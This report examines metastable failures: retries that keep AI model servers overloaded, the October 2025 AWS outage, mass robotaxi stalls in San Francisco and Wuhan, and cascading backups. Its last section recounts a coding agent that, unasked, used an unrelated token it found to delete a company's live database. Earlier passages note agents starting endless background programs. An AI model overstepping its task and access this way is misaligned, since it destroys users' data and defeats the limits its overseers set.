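Bronson and colleagues distinguish three states. A stable system has a low enough load to recover from a temporary overload by itself. A vulnerable system also works normally, but a large enough disturbance (the trigger) can push it into the failed state. In the failed state, a sustaining effect such as retries keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone.

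In their example, an application sends queries to a database and retries each failed query once. The database can answer 300 queries a second, and above that rate its answers come too late to be useful. Users send 200 queries a second, and everything works. Then the network fails for ten seconds. The application retries every failed query, so the database now receives 400 queries a second. At that rate new queries time out too, and the application retries them as well. After the network recovers, users still send only 200 queries a second, but the retries keep the load at 400.

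With 140 queries a second, retries would raise the load to only 280, below the database's capacity of 300, and the database would catch up. The threshold is 150, half of that capacity. If clients make up to *n* attempts per query, the system is safe only when the load before retries is below 1/*n* of its capacity.

Companies run vulnerable systems on purpose because it saves money. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database with the same limit of 300 requests a second. If a cache answers 90% of requests, the company can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database gets ten times what it can handle.

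Many triggers can start the same loop, so Bronson and colleagues consider the loop the root cause. Fixing the network in the example would prevent one outage, but a burst of visitors or a slow disk could cause another.

### How retries multiply

Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. Suppose the gift-card team's planner hands a task to the coder, the coder uses a tool, the tool calls a model through a library, and each of these four layers makes up to three attempts. If every attempt fails, one request from the planner's customer becomes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 requests to the provider. With five layers, the total is 243, according to Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*. OpenAI's Python library makes up to three attempts by default, according to Zhang and Wang's *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026).

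The multiplication reaches 81 only in a total outage. If attempts fail independently, the average is much lower until nearly everything fails:

| Attempts that fail | Requests reaching the provider per original request |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 56 |
| 100% | 81 |

The danger of retries is easy to miss because on a normal day they add little load and hide nearly all failures from users. In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, warns that a team that looks only at its daily error rate may keep adding retries, because the rate falls each time. The added retries can turn a small outage into a lasting one.

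### What incident reports show

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched over 600 public incident reports, none of them about AI agents, and found 21 metastable failures at companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Spotify. Retries helped sustain more than half of these failures, more than any other factor. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or hidden bugs, and about 35% of the incidents involved a surge in load. Outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and the longest lasted over three days.

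The study found only 21 cases out of 600, but these failures tend to be severe. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the decade before the study were metastable. The count of 21 could be too high or too low, because companies publish reports mainly on serious outages and the researchers had to judge some cases from incomplete descriptions.

The loop can also work by reducing the system's capacity instead of adding requests. In one case the researchers saw at Twitter, garbage collection, in which a program clears memory it no longer needs, kept the overload going. An overloaded program has more memory to clear, which leaves less time for requests, so even more of them pile up.

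### Looking for the tipping point

Testing every combination of settings on a real system would take far too long. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by AWS researchers, proposes starting with a rough mathematical model that takes seconds to run. Engineers then check the suspicious settings in a simulation, then in an imitation of the service on real machines, and finally in a stress test of the service itself.

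In their example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally gets 5. Clients give up after 5 seconds and retry up to five times. The rate rises to 15 a second for ten minutes and then returns to 5. The server recovers if its queue holds at most 35 requests, but with room for 150 it doesn't recover during the remaining half hour.

The reason is probably the waiting time. A full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to clear, so by the time the server reaches a request, the client has given up and sent another. The server works at full speed on answers that nobody is waiting for. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, before clients give up. A designer might have chosen the longer queue to avoid turning requests away.

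The models are approximate. On real machines, retries made up a 20% larger share of requests than in the simulation, and the researchers hadn't yet found out why. They have simulated at most three services that depend on each other.

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to prove that a design will recover. They describe the underlying fault as a loop of components that would each settle down on its own but that keep disturbing each other. For example, a server clears its queue while a client resends unanswered requests, and together they can keep the queue full forever. The researchers prove that, in their model, every metastable failure requires such a loop, but a loop doesn't always lead to a failure because the outcome also depends on the order in which the components do their work.

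That gives designers an alternative to turning users away. In the researchers' example, the failure disappears if the server answers original requests before retries, or if clients wait longer after each failed attempt. The researchers also redesigned a program that manages servers for a large gaming platform. When that program failed, the number of active servers kept swinging up and down, which didn't look like overload.

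Each proof covers a defined class of disturbances, such as several servers crashing, and applies to a simplified model of the software. It therefore shows robustness but not resilience, because a disturbance outside that class could still bring the system down.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025, a failure at AWS disrupted many online services for most of a day. The software involved was conventional automation, not AI agents. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the failure began, shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October.

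DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. They find it by looking up an address record. One program, the Planner, writes plans for this record. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans, so that if one copy fails, the others can continue.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans. A second Enactor applied one of them and began deleting old plans.
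3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which left the record empty.
5. The resulting inconsistency kept every Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the record by hand.

The DynamoDB database came back at 2:25 am, about two and a half hours after the failure began, but a second system was then overloaded by its own recovery work. This system manages the physical servers on which customers rent computing capacity, and it uses DynamoDB to renew a lease on each server every few minutes. Many leases had expired during the outage, and the system tried to renew them all once the database was back. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

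AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure because the system still couldn't make progress after the original cause had ended. Engineers had no established recovery procedure. At 4:14 am, they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which cleared the machines' queues. By 5:28 am, every server had a lease again.

A third system then had to send network settings to all the new machines, and it didn't return to normal until 10:36 am. This looks more like ordinary overload, because the system kept working through its backlog. But the delay made automatic health checks fail on machines that hadn't received their settings yet, and the automation took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers had to switch off part of that automation. The outage lasted about 14 and a half hours, and the original fault accounted for less than a fifth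 of that time.

AWS said it would fix the timing bug, test the lease system's recovery regularly and limit new work based on queue length. The last two address what kept the failure going and would help even if something other than DynamoDB triggered it.

### When the clients are agents

Agents can keep a service overloaded even without retries. In November 2026, Lu, Zhou and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions on a server that runs a language model (*When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*). An agent resends its growing conversation with every call. The median prompt in these recordings was 25,600 tokens long, and 98% of all prompt text had already appeared in the previous call. The server caches its earlier calculations so that it only has to process the new text.

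The researchers doubled the rate of new sessions for ten minutes and then returned it to normal. Over the next hour, useful output was 17 sessions, compared with 138 without the surge. The extra sessions had filled the cache, so the server had to reprocess earlier text, which slowed every call. Slower calls kept sessions open longer while new ones kept arriving, which crowded the cache further. The typical wait for the first word of a reply rose from 0.2 seconds to about a minute.

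To test this explanation, the researchers repeated the experiment with a burst of short sessions and ended them all when the burst was over. Service recovered within two minutes. When they let the sessions finish on their own, the backlog kept growing even after the last one ended.

Before the surge, the server had used only a twelfth of its capacity for processing prompts, so an operator watching the usual measures would have seen no warning. The main experiment used one model on two graphics processors. A surge of a third, rather than 100%, did no lasting harm there, but in simulations of busier systems, surges of 25% to 50% sometimes did.

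Zhang and Wang tested retries on a different model server. Calls arrived at 60% of the server's capacity, except during a surge of less than two minutes, when they arrived at 2.7 times capacity. Without retries, service recovered in eight or nine minutes. When clients gave up on each attempt after two minutes and retried up to three times, the server delivered no responses to calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge. This agrees with Bronson and colleagues' arithmetic, since four attempts per call raise the load from 60% of capacity to 240%.

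Cancelling requests when their clients gave up didn't restore service in any run, and only 12% to 38% of the later calls got through. A retry joined the back of a queue where the wait was about as long as the client's time limit, so it typically reached the front less than half a second before its client gave up again. In the runs that Zhang and Wang traced, about four-fifths of the prompt processing went to requests that the server later cancelled. The load was artificial and the models were small, but the queue would probably behave similarly with larger models.

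#### Reworded requests and extra helpers

The clients in these experiments were simple programs that sent the same request again. An agent can retry in more ways, and most of what follows about agent retries is inference.

An agent may reword its request after a timeout. The server may then treat the retry as a new request, so a rule that serves original requests first won't push it back in the queue. The agent may also start several helpers to work on the problem, each with its own retries and long conversation. And it may take a timeout as a sign that the task is hard and needs more effort, when the service needs less traffic. An ordinary program written to make three attempts stops after three, but if a model decides when an agent stops, the agent's code doesn't show how many attempts it will make.

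There is some evidence that an agent's decision to retry depends on irrelevant details, such as the order of its options. Liu and colleagues gave models a choice between retrying and other actions after a timeout, without making clear how far they could trust a status check. Two GPT models retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when the retry option came first. A developer who reorders the options could therefore change how much traffic the agents produce in an outage.

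Each attempt can also use many tokens. If all 81 attempts in the four-layer example resent a prompt of 25,600 tokens, a single step would use about two million tokens. Checking before a retry adds another request, possibly to the same overloaded service.

#### Documented loops

Agents can keep going even when there is no overload. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave agents access to email, files and the chat service Discord. The agents fell into conversations that used up resources without end. In response to harmless requests, they also readily started background programs with no stopping condition.

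Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 public agent projects for loops without an effective limit. Their tool flagged 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In one, a program called the model again whenever the model's reply included a web search request, and it added each result to the conversation. Common agent frameworks let developers limit the number of steps, but developers had left these limits out or put them where they didn't cover the loop.

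That is fewer than 1% of the projects, but the tool could find only loops that are visible in the code, so it would miss an agent that keeps rewording a hopeless request. The study also identified flaws rather than actual bills, so it doesn't show how often those flaws cost anyone money.

A runaway loop can keep going without overload, so it isn't quite a metastable failure. The two could combine if many agents looped at once. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes a stress test of 100 agents in a simulated provider outage. They all retried after the same fixed interval, so their requests arrived in waves, each exceeding the provider's limit. Some replies broke off partway, and the provider charged for the partial text even though the agents discarded it.

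The claim that agents' retries could keep a real provider down is still an inference. Isaacs and colleagues name an outage at OpenAI as a recent metastable failure, but they don't attribute it to agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that none of the results it cites on running models were measured on a fleet of coding agents. It also warns that investigators may stop at "the agent timed out" and blame the agent when the model server was overloaded. If that happens often, some outages prolonged by agents' retries may have gone unrecognised.

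### Cures and what they cost

#### Retry budgets

A retry budget limits retries as a share of all requests. Google's *Handling Overload* describes a limit of three attempts per request, combined with a rule that a client may retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. When most requests fail, the three-attempt limit alone lets traffic grow to almost three times its normal level, but adding the 10% rule keeps it to about 1.1 times. By the earlier arithmetic, the service is then safe with normal traffic up to about 91% of its capacity instead of 33%.

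The cost is that some requests fail although another attempt would have succeeded. Zhang and Wang compared a budget with a method that attaches each retry to the work already under way for the same request:

| With retries on | Did service recover? | What clients received |
|---|---|---|
| No control | No | No calls made after the surge |
| Cancel abandoned requests | No | 12% to 38% of calls made after the surge |
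| Retry budget | Yes | Many calls from the surge never answered |
| Attach retries to running work | Yes | Every call from the surge onwards, some late |

Attaching a retry to the first attempt is the better choice for an agent that can't continue without an answer. But this works only if the server hasn't cancelled that attempt and the retry is identical to the original request. The server would have to process a reworded request from the beginning.

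It therefore makes sense to also give agents a budget for the whole task that counts every model call, including reworded requests and calls by helpers. A limit of 50 calls per agent achieves little if the agent can start any number of helpers with 50 calls each. A task budget will sometimes stop an agent that was about to finish a hard job.

#### Waiting, and retrying in one place

Clients can also wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. Adding a random amount to each wait stops them from all retrying at the same moment, which is what the agents in *FailureAtlas* did. AWS's *Retry behavior* lists both measures, along with a retry quota, as defaults in AWS's software for developers.

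Waiting slows recovery for a client whose request would have succeeded immediately. It also isn't enough by itself, because waits usually have a maximum, and clients that reach it all keep retrying at that rate, according to the Amazon Builders' Library. It recommends limiting the number of attempts and retrying in only one layer, which would reduce the 81 requests to three. But if that layer is at the top, each retry repeats all the work the lower layers had finished. For an agent, retrying in its library is probably better than retrying in its planner, because the agent doesn't have to redo its reasoning.

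#### Turning work away

A service can also reject some requests so that it can answer the rest in time, which engineers call load shedding. Companies used it in over 55% of the cases that Huang, Magnusson and colleagues found. Google labels requests with one of four levels of importance and drops the least important first. The gift-card team might postpone a new background colour before it postpones a repair to the payment function. Some requests, such as a robotaxi's call for human help, are hard to reject.

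Rejecting a request takes some work, so a server can become overloaded even when it is mostly rejecting requests. Google therefore has clients hold back requests when the server has been rejecting many of them.

With agents, it matters whether the server rejects a new session or one that is nearly finished. Lu and colleagues designed a system that estimates how long each conversation will become and admits new sessions only if the cache has room. In simulated surges of three to six times the normal rate, the system completed at least 95% of sessions and turned away at most 2.2%. On real hardware, they tested only a version without the estimates, so it is unclear how well the full system would work.

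#### Restarting in stages

A failed system may not recover when demand returns to normal. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a service that worked at 10,000 requests a second and began to crash at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 will probably not stop the crashes, because most of the servers are down and those that return crash immediately. If only 10% are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000.

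Operators then raise the load slowly, because a restarted server has an empty cache. Its first requests take more work than usual, and full traffic could bring it down again. Users get reduced service in the meantime. Ending agents' sessions to free the server also discards their unfinished work, unless the agents have saved checkpoints.

Another weakness of emergency measures is that operators rarely use them. Brooker objects to policies that change during an overload because they make a system's behaviour harder to understand, and circuit breakers have the same problem, according to the Amazon Builders' Library. Google recommends regularly running a few servers close to overload to check that the protections still work. This reduces performance somewhat on ordinary days, but AWS engineers had to work out their recovery procedure during an outage.

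## Emergency stops and human backup in robotaxi fleets

Requests can overload people as well as servers. Robotaxi companies have two backups for situations their software can't handle: the car stops, and a remote worker helps it. Both usually work when one car has a problem, but in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026, so many cars stopped at once that the police or the fire service had to deal with them.

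### Why stopping counts as safe

When a driverless car can't continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged front sensor might halt immediately.

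The argument for stopping is simple. If the software can't make sense of the road, driving on risks a collision, while stopping usually costs only time. A stationary car can't run anyone over, and somebody can sort out the problem later. This is convincing for one car with a broken sensor, but it takes three things for granted:

- The car can reach a safe place to stop without hurting anyone on the way.
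- Few other cars stop at the same time.
- Help arrives soon.

At level 4 of the automation scale in SAE J3016, the main engineering standard, a system has to reach a "minimal risk condition" without a human driver. In a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith asked whether a stop in a live traffic lane should count as one. Under the standard, the answer can vary with the type of failure, which Smith thinks makes the concept nearly empty. If any state the system can manage is good enough, a car that can only ever stop in its lane meets this requirement.

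Smith proposes separating what a driving system can achieve from what people should expect of it. Suppose a collision with a deer destroys the sensors a car needs to find the shoulder. Stopping in the lane may then be the best the driving system can do, but it has still failed, because the road and the rest of the car would have allowed a better stop. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driving system could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is acceptable. He admits that it can be hard to tell where the driving system ends and the rest of the car begins.

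His test applies to one car at a time, so a hundred cars that each parked neatly on the shoulder would all pass, even if an ambulance had to use it.

#### When pulling over does the harm

Moving out of traffic can also be the wrong choice. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her 20 feet (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually shut down, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

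The car would have done less harm if it had stayed where it was. But a rule of always staying put would leave cars stopped in traffic lanes after every minor fault. To choose correctly between staying and moving, the software has to identify what has just happened, and a car often needs an emergency stop because its software has failed to do that.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In some cases, however, a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

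The two most detailed accounts are filings to the California Public Utilities Commission. One is by Waymo (2026). The other is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments. Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights go dark |
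| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 pm | The city sends out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo's hotline about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
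| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports to the city about robotaxis reach their peak |

The reports peaked after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Suspending a service prevents new trips, but it doesn't free cars that are already stuck.

#### How many cars stalled?

At most 829 Waymo robotaxis stalled. According to the company's filing, that is how many spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The often-repeated figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis is therefore a count of stops, not cars. It appears in two accounts of a March 2026 city hearing, one by the county's transport authority (SFCTA, 2026) and the other in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

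More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two, while SFCTA gives a total of at least 63. The city's records include at least four cases in which first responders moved a car. Waymo also says that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The company hasn't said how long the cars blocked traffic, which matters more than the number of stops.

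#### What it cost the city

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, spending more than two and a half hours on the line in total. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked him to get the cars off the road. Passengers also struggled to get help. Fortune (2025) describes one who gave up on the support line after about three minutes and walked home.

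Waymo's effect is difficult to separate from the blackout's. Emergency dispatchers took about 40% more calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to robotaxis, and the city's rail services also had to cut back. But the 42 incidents are probably an undercount, because city staff had more urgent work than reporting stalled cars.

### How a queue can stop a fleet

Waymo says the surge in requests created a backlog that delayed its answers. It had introduced the confirmation step early on, and the step had worked in smaller outages.

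A surge in requests for help can quickly overwhelm remote workers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, for a total of 500 requests an hour. If 20 remote workers need one minute per request, they can answer 1,200 an hour, so they are idle more than half the time. If a blackout then raises the rate to four requests per car per hour, the cars send 4,000 requests an hour and the backlog grows by 2,800 an hour.

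The queue's growth slows because a car waiting for an answer doesn't reach another junction, and so sends no new requests. The queue levels off when the moving cars send requests as fast as the staff can answer them. If each moving car sends four requests an hour, that happens with 300 cars moving and 700 standing still. Each wait then lasts 35 minutes, and the average car drives for only 15 minutes between waits. About 440 cars are already standing still after the first quarter of an hour.

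The same arithmetic shows what would help:

| Change during the blackout | Cars standing still | Length of each wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 35 minutes |
| Twice as many staff | 400 | 10 minutes |
| Half as many requests per car | 400 | 20 minutes |
| Half the cars off the road | 200 | 10 minutes |
| A quarter as many requests per car | About 17 | About 1 minute |

The fix in the last row works so well because it brings the load back below what the staff can handle. Waymo has chosen this kind of fix. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. It has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so it can react sooner. Both changes should help in the next blackout, but they may do little in an earthquake, when cars might request help with rubble, smoke or a cracked bridge, and no single message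 to the fleet would resolve all of those requests.

A more general fix would be a time limit. A car that gets no answer within, say, two minutes could clear the junction and park. Several companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that their cars do something similar, usually pulling over, if they can't reach a remote worker in time. The office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) points out that this assumes the car can find a safe place without the advice it is waiting for. At a dark junction, leaving may require the decision the car had asked a person to confirm.

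#### Staffing

Remote staff at Waymo advise the cars but don't drive them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) put the number on duty worldwide at about 70 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one person for every 43 cars. At a hearing two weeks later, Waymo's representatives declined to give supervisors the ratio of remote staff to cars.

The ratio alone wouldn't show whether the company has spare capacity. If each answer takes one minute, 70 people can handle 1.4 requests per car per hour, which may be several times the normal rate or barely above it. All seven companies that Markey's office asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

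The order in which staff help stopped cars may also matter. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car as a separate case wouldn't show which ones to free first. Blocking could also turn a backlog into an overload that sustains itself, since stuck cars would trap more cars, but there isn't enough public data to tell whether that happened.

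### Networks that need each other

Waymo's cars needed answers from its staff, and the company's facilities needed electricity from the failed grid. Smith notes that if the mobile network had also gone down, the cars couldn't have received any advice.

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), Buldyrev and colleagues studied how much this kind of dependence adds to the danger. One of their examples was Italy's blackout of 2003, in which failed power stations shut down communication equipment, which then brought down more power stations. Their model works like this:

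1. There are two networks, and every node in one needs a partner node in the other.
2. Some nodes in the first network fail at random. Any nodes cut off from its largest connected cluster fail too.
3. The partners of all these nodes fail, which cuts off further nodes in the second network.
4. Failures go back and forth until no more nodes are cut off.

In a single random network where nodes have four links on average, a large connected cluster survives until about 75% of the nodes fail. When two such networks depend on each other, the limit is about 39%. The collapse is also sudden, with nearly a third of the nodes still working just before the limit and almost none just beyond it. An operator who watched the damage increase gradually could therefore badly misjudge how much more the system could take.

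San Francisco had a small loop of this kind. The substation fire cut the power, and a Waymo car was in the way of the crews fighting the fire. The firefighters moved the car, so the loop did little damage, but such delays could add up with several thousand cars and a dozen fires.

The model's percentages don't apply to a real city, because nodes in the model fail completely when they lose their partner. Real phone masts may have batteries, and a car can sometimes park by itself. The model better supports the qualitative point that testing the cars, the phone network and the staff separately can make the whole system look safer than it is.

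### The Wuhan stop

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis in Wuhan run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads. The failure seems to have begun within the company's own systems, unlike the one in San Francisco, which began outside the fleet. Police began to receive reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said that at least 100 cars were affected, and some had stalled on overpasses and elevated roads.

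Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites local media reports that some passengers spent nearly two hours inside. Nobody was injured.

The police blamed a "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. A hundred cars stopping on the same evening suggests a common cause, such as faulty software or a lost central service, but this is an inference. Remote help may also work differently there. In *Comparing Robotaxis*, Smith wrote that Baidu's remote staff can steer, brake and accelerate a car themselves, but he didn't know what the cars would do if those staff failed to respond. If whatever stopped the cars also cut off the remote drivers, the fleet would have lost both backups at once.

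All three premises behind the emergency stop seem to have failed in Wuhan. Many cars stopped together, some stopped where passengers didn't dare get out, and help took a long time to reach some of those passengers. A car that stops on an elevated road because its own systems have failed would also fall short of Smith's standard, unless it had nowhere better to stop.

A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, Gioino reports, citing Bloomberg. Companies could no longer add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities. In August 2026, the authorities proposed a road safety law with specific duties for autonomous vehicles and their manufacturers. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* attributes the proposal to the Wuhan incident. Suspending permits keeps the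 next failure from involving more cars, but it doesn't make the existing cars less likely to stop together.

### Withdrawing before the trouble starts

A company can try to limit the number of stopped cars by running fewer cars when conditions get bad. Waymo did this in part on 18 November 2026, when a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. It tracked the storm for hours and reduced its fleet before pausing the whole Bay Area service at around 11 am, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

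Before the pause, several cars had already caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. One blocked the junction of Oak and Cole Streets, and another broke down on Bayshore Boulevard, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Only a handful of cases are known, compared with more than 60 retrievals in the blackout, but the two events are too different to say how much of the improvement came from the smaller fleet.

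The following week, Waymo acted earlier, announcing on Sunday, 22 November, that it would pause the service from 4 am on Monday, ahead of more storms and unusually high tides (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026)).

This approach depends on a forecast. In May 2026, an empty Waymo car in Atlanta drove onto a flooded road and stayed there for about an hour. According to Quartz (2026), the company said the rain had flooded roads before the National Weather Service issued any warning. Waymo suspended service in six US cities after floods that month, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). An earthquake would give even less notice, leaving little or no time to move the cars beforehand.

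Withdrawing robotaxis also removes transport when people may need it to evacuate. This is a minor inconvenience while most residents have other ways to travel, but it would be a serious failure in a city where many people had given up their cars for robotaxis. Smith wants emergency plans to cover that dependence.

### The case for and against new rules

Waymo told the state regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that called for new rules in that proceeding. It said its cars had recognised dark signals in the vast majority of cases and that it had already made improvements. It has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call. It also says its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco.

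If the crash figure is right, it is a strong argument for having the cars on the road, and a few bad evenings a year might be acceptable. But the figure is an average over mostly normal days, and it leaves out harms other than crashes, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. It is evidence that the cars are reliable, but it doesn't answer the critics' questions about resilience.

Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that regulators should respond to a mishandled blackout by demanding evidence that the company can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. Both think companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

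San Francisco has asked that companies write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, update them as the fleets grow, and test them with public agencies, on real roads if necessary. It also wants data on where cars stop and for how long. The city had a similar problem on a smaller scale in June 2025, though Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge". In June, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company.

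A California law gives companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a hotline that connects first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds. This is useful but wouldn't have been enough for the delayed ambulance. City staff asked Waymo to move that car at 5:28 pm and were still asking at 5:55 pm when a crew would arrive. A deadline for clearing the road would address the delay directly, though companies can reasonably object that their crews also have to get through traffic.

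The demand for proof seems justified, but a clean record can't provide it because large disasters are too rare. A company could replay its own request logs at five or ten times the normal rate and measure how long the answers take. This test would cost little and could have exposed the confirmation queue before the blackout.

### Calling on people when they are least prepared

People backed up automated systems long before robotaxis, and the main objection to the practice is also old. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined industrial plants and aircraft, where automatic controls had replaced most manual work. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. Operators who rarely control the process lose the skill to do so, and in an emergency they have little time to work out what state it is in. She concluded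 that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in.

Her argument fits robotaxis only partly. Waymo's remote staff answer questions all day rather than watching a screen for hours waiting for something to happen, so they should be well practised at judging a single junction. But they, the hotline dispatchers and the recovery crews rarely practise for an evening when everyone needs them at once. Hurried answers could also be dangerous. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car wrong information.

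Better software could make such evenings worse if it led the company to cut its remote staff. If improvements reduced the normal rate in the invented fleet of 1,000 cars from one request per car every two hours to one every ten, the company could go from 20 remote staff to four without making them busier. If a blackout still produced four requests per car per hour, 940 cars would end up standing still instead of 700, and each wait would last almost four hours instead of 35 minutes.

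Avoiding this means paying staff who have little to do most days, or training other employees to step in and rehearsing with them. Waymo says it can add remote staff as demand rises, and it has given its hotline dispatchers more training. At the hearing, the company couldn't say how many extra people it had hired to handle surges.

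## Backups and repairs that cause further damage

A backup may be lost along with the original, and a repair may cause new damage. Both happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small software company, when a coding agent tried to fix a minor problem.

### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. It kept its data with a hosting company called Railway. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, an agent deleted the live database. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

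1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created this token to add and remove web domains.
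4. It sent Railway a single delete command, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live data, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter whose bookings no longer existed. Crane spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. The old backup also caused a new problem, because the payment service kept billing recent customers who had no account in the restored database.

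Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, agrees with Crane's on the main events but differs on two points. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the easiest way to create a token on Railway's website gave it more access than the job needed. Crane also believed that the recent backups were gone. Abdelwahab says that the delete command only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026), and Abdelwahab says that PocketOS got all of it back.

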